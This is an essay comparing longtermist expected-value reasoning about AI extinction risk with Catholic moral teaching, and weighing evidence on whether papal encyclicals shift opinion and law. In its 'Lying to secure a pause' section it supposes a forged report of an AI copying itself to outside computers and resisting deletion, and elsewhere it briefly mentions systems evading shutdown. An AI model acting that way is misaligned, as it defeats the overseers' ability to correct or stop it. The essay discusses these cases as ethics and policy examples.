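| Reduction in risk | Lives saved in expectation, counting 8 billion people | Counting 10¹⁶ future people |
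|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One in 100,000, for $1 billion (Greaves and MacAskill) | 80,000, at $12,500 each | 100 billion, at one cent each |
| A millionth of a percentage point (Bostrom) | 80 | 100 million |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000. On their figures, a donor who counts only people alive today should buy bednets, while one who also counts future people should fund AI safety.

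But that result depends on the cautious estimate of risk. The same paper reports that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1% to 10%. If the money still prevented one catastrophe in a hundred, and each would kill everyone, saving a present life would cost $1,250 at a risk of 1% and $125 at a risk of 10%. Anyone who believed the alarming forecasts of September 2026 could therefore prefer AI safety to bednets without counting future people.

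Tiny reductions in existential risk matter enormously only if we count future people. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If we count only people alive today, the same cut would save about 80 lives on average, which a good hospital can also do.

Even the larger figure depends on what happens after the immediate danger has passed. Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) describes a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad also argues that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so.

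If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last only about ten centuries. With ten billion people in each, cutting this century's risk to 9% would save about a billion lives in expectation. That is twelve times the figure when only people alive today are counted, but only a hundred-thousandth of 100 trillion. The total reaches 100 trillion only if the risk soon falls close to zero and stays there, as it might if Ord is right about the ledge. Thorstad concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, which is awkward for campaigners who emphasise how high it is.

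### Acts that no outcome can justify

John Paul II rejected this way of deciding what is right long before the debate about AI. In *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), his encyclical on the foundations of morality, he argues that whether an act is good or bad depends mainly on its "object", the kind of behaviour the person deliberately chooses, rather than on the person's intention or the circumstances, including the consequences. He takes an example from Thomas Aquinas of someone who robs in order to feed the poor. The intention is good, but the act is still wrong because the person has chosen to rob.

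John Paul II rejects consequentialism, which he defines as judging an act solely by its foreseeable consequences, and proportionalism, which weighs an act's good and bad effects to find the greater good or lesser evil in the situation. A proportionalist can agree that lying is usually bad and still allow a lie that prevents something much worse. The pope objects that neither theory can absolutely prohibit any kind of act, whereas the Church teaches that some acts are always seriously wrong. His examples, quoted from the Second Vatican Council, include genocide, torture, slavery and working conditions that treat people as "mere instruments of profit". Finnis (2015), in *Veritatis Splendor*, regards these absolute prohibitions as the encyclical's central teaching.

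One of John Paul II's reasons is that choices shape the person who makes them as well as the world. A man who tortures a prisoner to save a city makes himself a torturer, even if the city survives. Another, more practical reason is that nobody can calculate all the good and bad effects of an act, so he asks how such debatable sums could justify an absolute obligation. This is a fair question to put to longtermists, since Greaves and MacAskill use estimates of the future population that range from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴. Longtermists can reply that a rough estimate is better than none when someone has to choose between two good causes.

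The pope would not necessarily disagree. He writes that responsibility demands attention to consequences, but that consequences alone cannot settle whether an act is right. He also distinguishes prohibitions, which have no exceptions, from positive duties, which people must apply with prudence because other duties may be more urgent. A Catholic could therefore use expected value to choose between two charities, but not to excuse an act that the Church always forbids.

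Catholic moralists use the doctrine of double effect to judge whether an act that does harm is permissible. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes accept a foreseen harm as a side effect but may never intend it as an end or a means. The good must also be in proportion to the harm, and the harmful act must be necessary to achieve the good. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, credits Aquinas with introducing the doctrine. Aquinas allowed a man to kill an attacker in self-defence if he intended only to save his own life.

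### Lying to secure a pause

Suppose campaigners believe a pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but the public is not interested. One of them offers to forge a laboratory's incident report describing how an AI system copied itself to outside computers and resisted deletion. The forgery would probably frighten legislators into acting.

A consequentialist would have to ask what happens if somebody exposes the forgery. People might then stop believing genuine warnings, and the risk might rise to 12%. On these numbers, the forgery lowers the expected risk only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Most consequentialists would probably think exposure more likely than that and refuse, but a more skilful forger could overcome their objection by making exposure less likely.

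A Catholic following Aquinas would refuse to commit the forgery without calculating its expected benefits. Riedener writes that Thomists generally must not kill, lie or steal to reduce existential risk. The doctrine of double effect does not justify the forgery, because the pause happens only if people believe something false, which makes deceiving them a means rather than a side effect.

The doctrine gives a different answer about the harm a pause would do. A pause might delay new medicines, and some patients who could have lived would die. The legislators who voted for it would not intend those deaths, and the deaths would not make anyone safer. The legislators could accept the deaths if the danger was grave enough and no gentler measure would work. Catholics have to weigh consequences here too. A legislator who puts the risk at 10% could vote for the pause, while another who puts it at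 one in a million could apply the same principle and vote against it.

A campaigner who quotes only the most frightening forecasts is harder to judge, because every statement may be true and Catholic moralists have long accepted that people need not reveal everything they know. But leaving out the lower estimates to make the public think experts agree is still an attempt to deceive.

The leading longtermists do not recommend lying either. Bostrom's principle is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls it a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends. *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book on longtermism, describes the altruism of effective altruists as "bounded" by respect for other people's rights. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the long-term good justifies atrocities. They point out that there is nearly always another way to do about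 as much good, and they accept that some acts, such as torture, may always be wrong.

They seem to put lying in a different category. They mention Kant's "notorious" view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and note the common objection that it ignores what is at stake. If a lie to save one friend is permissible, a lie with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone is hard to rule out on principle. The disagreement would matter most to campaigners who had tried everything else, and people who think extinction is close may well believe they have.

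### Riedener's case against extinction

Stefan Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, uses ideas from Aquinas to show that someone can be extremely concerned about extinction without trying to maximise value. He thinks many other Christians could accept these ideas in some form. His argument covers only extinction that humans bring on themselves and that leaves no non-human intelligence to succeed them.

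One of these ideas is natural law. Aquinas thought that God's plan for human beings can be seen in their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. An individual may remain celibate, because the duty to continue the species belongs to "the multitude". If humanity destroyed itself, it would permanently fail in this duty and could no longer fulfil any of its other purposes.

Riedener's argument from humility is about pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Pride here means reaching for a power that belongs to God, such as the power to decide who lives and dies. If humanity died out because of a technology it wrongly thought it could control, it would have overestimated itself and prevented perhaps millions of billions of lives. Leo XIV used the Tower of Babel to criticise a similar ambition.

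He also argues from humanity's place in creation. For Aquinas, human beings are made in God's image because they are the only bodily creatures who can know God. Aquinas therefore sees a difference in kind between a planet of flourishing societies and one inhabited by a single lizard enjoying the sun, where nothing is made in God's image. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would say the two planets differ only in degree.

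These arguments do not require adding up lives. A future with one billion people in each century would continue the species and preserve God's image just as well as one with ten billion, but a longtermist who accepted Bostrom's premises would consider the smaller population a huge loss. Riedener doubts that Christian charity requires larger populations, because he thinks charity is "more about making people happy than about making happy people".

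Riedener then considers the excuse that nobody intends extinction. Aquinas held that someone who kills by accident, without taking due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. Riedener compares humanity to a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. The comparison fits the AI industry if Stuart Russell is right that leading developers admit they have a good chance of killing everyone. The doctrine of double effect would not excuse them, because there are less risky ways to get most of the benefits.

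Riedener concludes that avoiding extinction is a perfect duty, one that nobody can fulfil by doing good elsewhere. An AI company could not make up for endangering humanity by paying for vaccines. He is stricter here than longtermists, who treat risk reduction as one way of helping people and compare it with other ways.

But Riedener probably overstates how strict the duty is, because his own test for due care involves weighing an activity's expected good against its expected harm. A driver has a perfect duty not to run people over but may still drive with reasonable caution. It is also unclear what the duty requires of ordinary believers. Riedener writes about what humanity must do collectively and sets aside what each person must do, yet he concludes that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce existential risk. A company that trains a dangerous system is like a speeding driver.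 A parishioner who donates to safety research is more like a passer-by trying to stop the car, and it is much less obvious that she has a perfect duty to do so.

### People who may never exist

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on counting people who do not yet exist. The usual alternative is a person-affecting view, which gives people a reason to make lives good but no reason to create more good lives. Greaves and colleagues concede that, on such a view, extinction "would not be so bad" and might even be good.

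Catholics need not accept either position. They can consider the end of the human race a terrible loss without believing that a couple wrongs the children they never have, or that 20 billion people are twice as good as 10 billion. Leo's teaching that each person's dignity is infinite also makes it hard to add up people's worth, because twice infinity is no larger than infinity. Numbers still matter, however. A rescuer with one boat should usually go where more people are drowning, even though they all have equal worth.

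Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to defend giving moral weight to future people. Climate policies affect which couples meet and when they conceive, and therefore who is born, yet governments clearly ought to protect whoever is alive in 2150. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the future, but it shows only that later generations should have good lives. A Catholic can accept that without wanting as many people as possible to be born.

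Some Catholics are trying to bring the two traditions closer. *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, written for a Catholic publication, draws on scripture and early Christian writers to help believers feel a moral connection with their descendants. That connection could make them more willing to make sacrifices for the future, while a calculation involving a number as large as 10^16 may not.

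### Providence and the end of the world

Some believers think God would not let humanity die out, but Riedener finds little comfort in the reasons they might give. God might protect the creatures made in his image, Christ's redemption might seem futile if humanity perished two thousand years later, and God promised after Noah's flood never to destroy all life that way again. But the promise is about floods, and the Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear. A God who has allowed so much suffering might also allow extinction.

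Riedener adds that Christians who trust in God still check their brakes. Dominic Roser, another contributor to the book for which Riedener wrote the paper, suggests that Christianity justifies giving up some control. Riedener replies that God's existence should make people either fully cautious or not cautious at all. This seems to overlook a middle position, since a Christian could check her brakes as carefully as anyone and still think that faith excuses her from devoting her whole life to road safety.

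Christians believe that the dead live on, so extinction would not destroy everything of value, as it might for an atheist. That belief may change how they grieve, but it does not justify risking extinction. Christians believe a murder victim has an immortal soul, yet they consider the murder no less serious. Belief in a final judgment does not settle policy either, since Peter Thiel drew on the same biblical prophecies to warn against regulators.

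### Small probabilities

Maximizing expected value can mean taking very strange gambles. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble is worth a thousand times more in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one instead of the thousand. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

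They also explain why it is hard to reject such gambles consistently. Someone could start with the certain thousand, accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, then make another such trade, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but enough of them lead to the gamble. Anyone who refuses the gamble must at some point turn down an enormous gain to avoid a very slightly lower chance of success.

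The Church does not require anyone to maximise expected value, but due care still involves probabilities. Aquinas thought that harmful consequences do not make an act worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. Riedener rejects this, because it would be wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they killed someone below only 5% of the time. He would reinterpret the doctrine using expected value or a similar idea. Thomists may then multiply harms by their probabilities to judge whether an act is reckless, but not to find the best act available.

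The problem is more serious for asteroids than for AI. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of one in 150 million for the remaining chance of a collision with a very large asteroid in the next century. For AI, even their deliberately low estimate is one in a thousand, and many people take greater precautions against smaller risks. An individual's chance of preventing a catastrophe is much smaller. If $1 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces it by one in ten billion.

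### Present harms and future ones

Éric Salobir complained in 2024 that the technology industry pursued long-term gains and ignored immediate harm, and *Antiqua et Nova* called the misuse of AI more pressing than its theoretical risks. Secular critics have a similar objection to longtermism. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* accuses MacAskill of reducing people, animals and the climate crisis to "calculations about value maximization".

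Aquinas supports these critics up to a point, because he taught that people should love those closely connected to them more than others. Riedener answers that this applies to charity but not to the duty to avoid doing harm. Leaving a bomb that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as leaving one that will kill someone next month. His argument is convincing when applied to a company that builds a dangerous system. It is less helpful to a bishop dividing a budget between a food bank and a course on AI safety, because the harm he would be preventing is done by others.

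People who warn about AI risk can better answer the bishop by saying that the catastrophe may happen to people he already knows. According to his interviewer, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. If he is anywhere near right, the choice is between certain and uncertain harm, and both could affect the same children.

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Independent testing before release could detect both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a system that evades shutdown. The dispute remains over money and legislators' time, which are harder to share.

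### Successors to humanity

Most advocates and Catholics agree that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone and left nothing behind. They may disagree about whether this would still be terrible if AI left something better. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason to think a biological species matches what people have reason to value. He thinks it could be very desirable for humans to change into something else, and that permanently preventing this might be an existential catastrophe.

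Ord would accept digital beings as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil its potential, but not if they had little value. He leaves that choice to later generations and wants them to make it slowly and deliberately.

The Vatican's criticism of transhumanism and Leo's view of the human person both weigh against creating successors to humanity. The Church teaches that body and soul form one human nature, which God took on in Christ. If machines replaced human beings, a Catholic would probably call it extinction, however clever or contented the machines were. The Church could therefore welcome a permanent ban on creating successors, even though Bostrom could consider it a disaster.

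The Catholic position is not strictly tied to biology. Aquinas thought that people are made in God's image because of their intellect, so a person with altered genes who could still reason and love would presumably remain a person. Riedener leaves open whether humans who turned themselves into an AI would abandon their purpose or fulfil it, and whether a more perfect form of reason would make the universe more valuable.

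Advocates are also divided. At the Vatican, Max Tegmark warned about executives who want to design humanity's descendants, and advocates who share his view are closer to Leo on this than to Bostrom. Advocates who disagree with him could still support a temporary prohibition, since the deliberate choice Ord describes would take time, but the coalition might break up when someone had to decide whether to lift it.

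### Whether an AI could matter morally

Greaves and MacAskill think AI systems could one day be conscious, because leading theories in the philosophy of mind do not tie consciousness to biology. They also find it plausible that such beings would have a moral status at least comparable to that of humans. In their scenario where civilisation spreads across the Milky Way, including digital life raises the estimated number of future lives from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵.

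Leo denies in his encyclical that machines are persons, and *Antiqua et Nova* holds that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would only function as if it were. A philosopher who thinks the right kind of information processing is enough for a mind will say that the Church is assuming what it has to prove. Catholics can reply that the philosopher also relies on an unproven assumption, since nobody has shown that processing alone produces experience.

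If the Church is wrong, people might create billions of suffering minds and treat them as tools, while if Greaves and MacAskill are wrong, people might hand the future to machines that feel nothing and think of it as progress. The Church could guard against its mistake without calling any machine a person. It does not regard animals as persons, but it teaches that people should not make them suffer needlessly, and it could say the same about AI systems if there were good evidence that they suffer.

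The dispute over the moral status of AI has little effect on the case for preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI safety does far more good than bednets even when they assume only 10¹⁴ future people, a figure that excludes digital minds and life in space. The dispute matters much more for deciding what kind of future to want.

### How far the contrast holds

Many AI risk advocates do not rely on expected value. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he had always found the argument from huge numbers "a bit like a trick", and that people in the humanities find it alarming. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists the five moral foundations he offers in his book, which include the value of the future and the harm to people alive at the time. Ord also argues from the past, using the conservative thinker Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations.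 People alive today inherited a world that about 10,000 generations built, and if an existential catastrophe happened, they would be the first to fail to pass it on.

Ord's two other foundations are close to Riedener's arguments. Ord thinks humanity lacks virtues such as patience and prudence, like an adolescent who risks a whole life for one afternoon. He also suggests that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, which would make their loss cosmically significant. A Catholic could accept nearly all of this and still reject Bostrom's arithmetic.

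Other advocates argue from precaution, consent or rights. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would make developers wait for scientific consensus on safety, a precautionary rule, and for strong public support, a form of consent. The argument from rights is that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people without their permission. A man who points a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged her even if the gun does not fire, and even if he had bet on the result and planned to give his winnings to charity.

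This argument is simpler than the one about 10¹⁶ people, and probably more persuasive to a congregation. But every driver imposes some risk of death on strangers without asking them, so the argument's supporters have to explain how much risk is too much, and that again requires the disputed forecasts.

Catholic ethics also depends on forecasts, because the absolute prohibitions in the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* settle very few questions about AI. The Holy See treats letting a machine decide to kill as wrong in itself, but none of the encyclical's absolute prohibitions forbids training a very powerful model. Most of what popes have asked for, such as oversight and help for workers who lose their jobs, requires prudent judgment about what would work. A Catholic who wants to prohibit superintelligence therefore has to argue that building it would be reckless, which depends partly on how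 likely it is to go wrong.

They could still disagree about consent. Suppose voters in every country approved, in honest referendums, a project that might cure most diseases but had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Advocates who object only that companies are gambling with other people's lives without permission could then object only on behalf of children and anyone who voted no. By Riedener's reasoning, the project would still be an act of pride, because the voters would have no right to risk humanity's survival.

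## Whether religious backing changes opinion or law

AI risk advocates who seek the Church's support assume it will change what people think and what governments do. *Magnifica Humanitas* is too recent to test this properly. But religious leaders also took sides on cloning, industrial labour, nuclear weapons and climate change, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

### The cloning analogy

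In 2024, Tegmark asked the Church to support a pause and cited human cloning as evidence that its opposition works. According to Catholic News Service, he said people could have made a lot of money from cloning, but the Church opposed it and it is now "illegal everywhere".

The law is less uniform. Dozens of countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, ban cloning a baby. The United States has no federal ban, although its Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop an attempt and several states have their own bans. Many other countries have never passed a law on it.

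There is no binding global treaty on human cloning either, partly because of the Church's allies. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban cloning babies, a practice nearly every government opposed. The Holy See wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research too, because the Church teaches that nobody may create a human embryo in order to destroy it. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted the broader ban, but Britain and other countries that allowed such research refused. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration asking states to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Holy See's side got most of the wording it wanted, but a narrower demand might have produced a treaty.

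There are also simpler explanations for why nobody has cloned a baby. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists of every belief thought it reckless to try cloning a child. Few people wanted a clone, since most infertile couples had other options, and no government feared losing a war by falling behind in cloning. Tegmark has a point about money, because companies sell cloned pets, but a market for cloned children would have been small and very risky.

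The Vatican's doctrine office condemned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1987, even for married couples, yet more than ten million children have been born through it. Cloning embryos for research also went ahead, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. The Church opposed all of these practices, but governments widely banned only the cloning of babies, which hardly anybody wanted. The cases are few, but they suggest that demand mattered more than the Church's opposition. AI is in wide demand, which makes it much more like IVF than like cloning babies.

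### Labour and nuclear weapons

Transformer wrote that *Rerum Novarum* "in many ways" worked and helped inspire labour reforms. Some labour reforms preceded it, however. Britain limited children's hours in textile factories in 1833, and Germany introduced sickness insurance for workers in 1883, partly to weaken the socialists. Unions and socialists had already built a movement for reform when Leo XIII added his support.

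Leo XIII's influence on Catholics is easier to believe. He told them that workers could form associations and that the state could intervene to protect them, and Catholic unions and parties grew across Europe over the following decades. In the United States, the priest John Ryan developed the encyclical's argument in *A Living Wage* (1906) and campaigned for the minimum-wage laws that states began to pass in 1912, twenty-one years after *Rerum Novarum*. Brookings suggests that historians may credit Leo XIV with stronger digital oversight "decades from now". This may be a realistic timescale for an encyclical, but it is too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

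The nuclear precedent is closer to what Levin had in mind when he asked for a consultation on AGI. In October 1981 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences brought together specialists who concluded that doctors could do very little for the victims of a nuclear war. John Paul II then sent delegations of scientists to explain this to the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and to the United Nations. The scientists supplied the findings, and the pope got them a hearing. (The assembly at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026 used a similar combination for AI in nuclear systems.)

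American bishops went further in May 1983. In their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, they rejected any first use of nuclear weapons, accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament, and supported a halt to new weapons that both sides could verify. The next day the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze. The freeze already had strong support. A similar resolution had failed by only two votes the previous August, before the Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York. The bishops made the cause more respectable, particularly among Catholics who distrusted the peace movement, but nobody can say how many votes that changed.

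People already knew that nuclear weapons could destroy a city, so the Church had only to persuade them about the morality of using and keeping such weapons. But many people still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What *Laudato Si'* did to opinion

Climate change provides much better evidence, because researchers knew that Francis was about to publish *Laudato Si'* in June 2015 and had surveys ready. Francis accepted a scientific forecast that much of the public disputed and said people had a moral duty to act on it, which is what many advocates want Leo to do for AI.

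*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, including an extra sample of 711 Catholics. Interviewers questioned half of them shortly before the encyclical came out and half in the two weeks afterwards. A single scale combined their answers on whether humans were causing climate change, how serious it was, and whether most scientists agreed it was happening.

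Only 29% of the people interviewed afterwards had heard of the encyclical. Overall, those who knew about it, or had heard that it was coming, were no more concerned about the climate than those who did not. But knowing about it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Catholics split in much the same way as everybody else.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between religious and political loyalties. Suppose a conservative Catholic hears that the pope accepts human-caused warming, while the politicians and radio hosts she trusts do not. She can change her mind about the climate and disagree with her political friends, or she can decide that the pope is no authority on the subject. The second is easier, and Catholic politicians gave her an example to follow. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the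 pope, and Rick Santorum thought the Church should leave science to scientists.

When interviewers asked how credible Francis was on "moral obligations to address climate change", conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated him lower than those who had not. The question was about morality, not climate science, so his standing suffered where a pope's authority ought to be strongest.

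These effects were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong opinions about the climate follow the news about it, so they were more likely to hear of the encyclical. To check for this, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after publication. The 175 who learned about the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about the climate. Conservatives again gave Francis lower ratings, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing to do so than other conservatives. The safest conclusion is that opinion on climate change hardly moved in the first few weeks, while people's opinion of the pope shifted to fit their existing views on it. A later analysis, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), found that people accepted or rejected the message largely according to how credible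 they thought Francis was, which in turn depended on their politics.

In *The Francis Effect* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015), Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities reached the more hopeful conclusion that Francis's teaching contributed to greater public engagement with global warming. They surveyed the same 905 people in the spring of 2015 and again in October, according to Commonweal. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66%, and the share of Catholics from 64% to 74%, as reported in Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*.

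Questioning the same people twice measures change well, but it does not identify the cause. Between the two surveys, Francis visited the United States and spoke at the United Nations, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference. The larger rise among Catholics points to Francis, but if Catholics made up about a fifth of the sample, as they do of the population, that result depends on fewer than 200 people. Both teams may also be right. Li and colleagues stopped interviewing in early July, when commentators were still arguing over the encyclical, and they suggest that opinion may have moved later as the coverage became less hostile.

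When researchers asked Catholics directly, most did not think the pope had changed their views. *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (Religion News Service, 2015) reports that 6% said he had influenced them a lot, 6% some and 23% a little. In a University of Michigan survey, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced of warming (Feldscher, *Pope helps Americans believe in climate change*, 2015). People are not very good at knowing what changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

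Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2016, eleven months after Pope Francis's climate encyclical. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*, they surveyed 1,212 American adults online, first showing a randomly chosen half a photograph of Francis and asking how familiar they were with his views. Those who had just seen the photograph were more likely to call climate change a moral issue, and the effect was clear among Republicans. Seeing it also made Democrats, but not Republicans, feel more personally responsible for causing climate change and for dealing with it.

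The photograph had the strongest effect on people who already knew what Francis thought, so it probably reminded them of his message rather than teaching them anything. Schuldt's team did not test whether the effect lasted a day, let alone until an election.

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, distinguish two ways a leader like Francis might persuade people. He could change what they believe about the world, or he could make them reconsider its moral importance. This distinction helps reconcile the other studies, since Li and colleagues mostly asked about facts and found little change in opinion, while Schuldt's team asked about morality and responsibility and found some. If AI is similar, a pope could persuade people that gambling with humanity's survival is wrong but would do much less to persuade them that AI companies are doing it.

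### How little reached the parishes

Most American Catholics surveyed in 2015 had not heard about *Laudato Si'* in church, although the church's hierarchy seems an efficient way to spread a message. The pope can instruct bishops, who oversee priests, who speak to congregations every week. Li and colleagues cite a July 2015 survey in which 40% of American Catholics had heard of the encyclical, and only 23% of those, or about one Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. By October, according to Religion News Service, 18% of Catholics said they had heard the pope's views on warming discussed at least a little in church, while 56% had come across them in the media.

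In *US Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change*, Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke (2021) examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their dioceses' publications between June 2014 and June 2019, from a year before the encyclical to four years after it. Only 93, fewer than one in a hundred, mentioned climate change. Some of those played down the encyclical or cast doubt on its account of the climate.

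The bishops could avoid writing about climate change without contradicting Francis, because each bishop decides what to write about in his own newspaper. Many had other priorities, such as abortion and religious liberty, and a column on the climate would also have annoyed conservative parishioners, including some donors. Their national conference had called for action on climate change in 2001, but a conference statement evidently does not oblige bishops to talk about the issue locally.

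A count of columns leaves out sermons and any action a bishop took without writing about it, such as putting solar panels on his schools. But AI risk advocates who win over the Vatican would still have to win over dioceses one at a time, so the Future of Life Institute's grants for local courses make more sense than a strategy aimed only at the pope.

### Public opinion since *Magnifica Humanitas*

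Americans were already uneasy about AI when Leo published his encyclical. The Center Square's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses* (2026) cites a survey, released by Elon University in September 2025, in which more than half expected AI to do more harm than good to human capacities such as empathy and deep thinking over the next ten years. If a later poll finds Americans worried about AI, their worry may therefore have nothing to do with him.

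The Economist and YouGov polled Americans about AI within a week of the presentation. Scanlon reports in *Poll* that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The poll also found that 61% agreed with Leo that people can use AI for good as long as they protect human dignity, and 83% agreed that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy and pain.

These figures show that Leo's views are popular, but not that he made them popular, because Scanlon gives no earlier results for comparison. The pollsters could test his influence by giving half of the respondents Leo's sentence with his name and the other half the same sentence without it. They would also need to ask about superintelligence, because someone who is sure that machines feel nothing may be more relaxed about extinction.

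Opinions of Leo are already dividing along party lines. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports a survey that began the day after he presented the encyclical. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view of him rose from 6% to 22%, while the share among Catholic Democrats rose from 2% to 5%. The survey included no questions about AI, and Leo's public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Iran probably explains most of the change. YouGov (2026) found that even before the encyclical, Republicans who disliked Leo outnumbered those who liked him by 13 percentage points.

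This pattern limited Francis, and it could limit Leo when Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax. A conservative Catholic who wanted to dismiss Leo's views on AI could quote his own statement that the Church has no technical answers.

AI, however, is less partisan than climate change was in 2015. Transformer reported in December 2025 that blocking state AI laws was unpopular with voters across party lines, and that 57% opposed a bill in Congress that could do so. Catholic Republicans who want limits on AI can agree with Leo without breaking with their political allies, as long as those limits do not become a Democratic cause.

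### Washington and Silicon Valley

Vance said he had read only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical, but that it sounded "very profound". Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, dismissed it as "editorializing", according to The Center Square. Neither man said it would change government policy. Vance had already said that moral leadership on AI was a job for the Church, so his praise did not commit him to any policy.

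Tech Brew reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave lukewarm support to Leo's concern about AI dominating people but objected to the remedy, arguing that governments with sweeping powers over AI could use them for censorship and surveillance. Peter Thiel has a similar fear of regulators, though unlike Sacks he connects it to the Antichrist. The objection is reasonable for some kinds of regulation, and Leo's call for independent oversight does not fully answer it, since somebody would have to appoint the overseers.

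Catholic policy experts were more optimistic about Congress. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that they saw the encyclical shaping conversations and thought it could lead to rules on children's online safety and workers' protections. They are well placed to hear such conversations, but they also want the encyclical to succeed. Congress was already under pressure on both issues.

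Some readers used the encyclical to argue against the advocates' priorities. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praises Leo for seeing that a "culture of power" threatens people's dignity more immediately than "a sentient supercomputer" does. Because Leo left out superintelligence, a commentator who considers it a distraction can claim his support as easily as PauseAI can.

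*At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*, a New York Times report (Metz, 2026), described Silicon Valley's response as "fairly muted". Metz spoke to Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher who co-founded AGI House, a shared home in San Francisco where AI researchers hold seminars and build software. Nixon, who compared AI's abilities to the Second Coming, thought the Church could not have a position on AI "because they don't understand it", and that Silicon Valley noticed the event only because Christopher Olah spoke. He and his friends discussed the encyclical that evening and agreed that it would have little effect on the industry.

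Levin had hoped that a papal warning would show uneasy researchers that they were not alone. The dismissal by Nixon's circle is only weak evidence against this, because people who live in a house named after AGI are among the least likely to be uneasy. A researcher with private doubts also might not share them with a reporter. Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, however, welcomed Leo's call to share AI's patents, data and infrastructure more widely. Three months later, Bill Gates and a Silicon Valley congressman had also endorsed the encyclical, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026).

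The heads of the companies building the most advanced systems matter more, and they were quiet. Letters from Leo's *The Grand Humbling*, an account sympathetic to the pope, complained in the week of publication that "the men who actually own AI said nothing". Several AI companies called for slower development in September, but for safety reasons that did not come from the encyclical.

### The US bishops' task force

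The clearest institutional response came from the American bishops. On 16 September 2026 the administrative committee of their national conference met with technology firms and AI specialists, then created a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Its chairman is Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. The same day, more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" on AI and for legislation to protect children online.

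The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the meeting as a response to Leo's appeal for cooperation. This is good evidence of influence, because the bishops gave the encyclical as their reason for doing something they had not done before. But it was not their only reason, since their spokesperson also said that "recent events" had made action more urgent. AI researchers' warnings about extinction were in the news that month.

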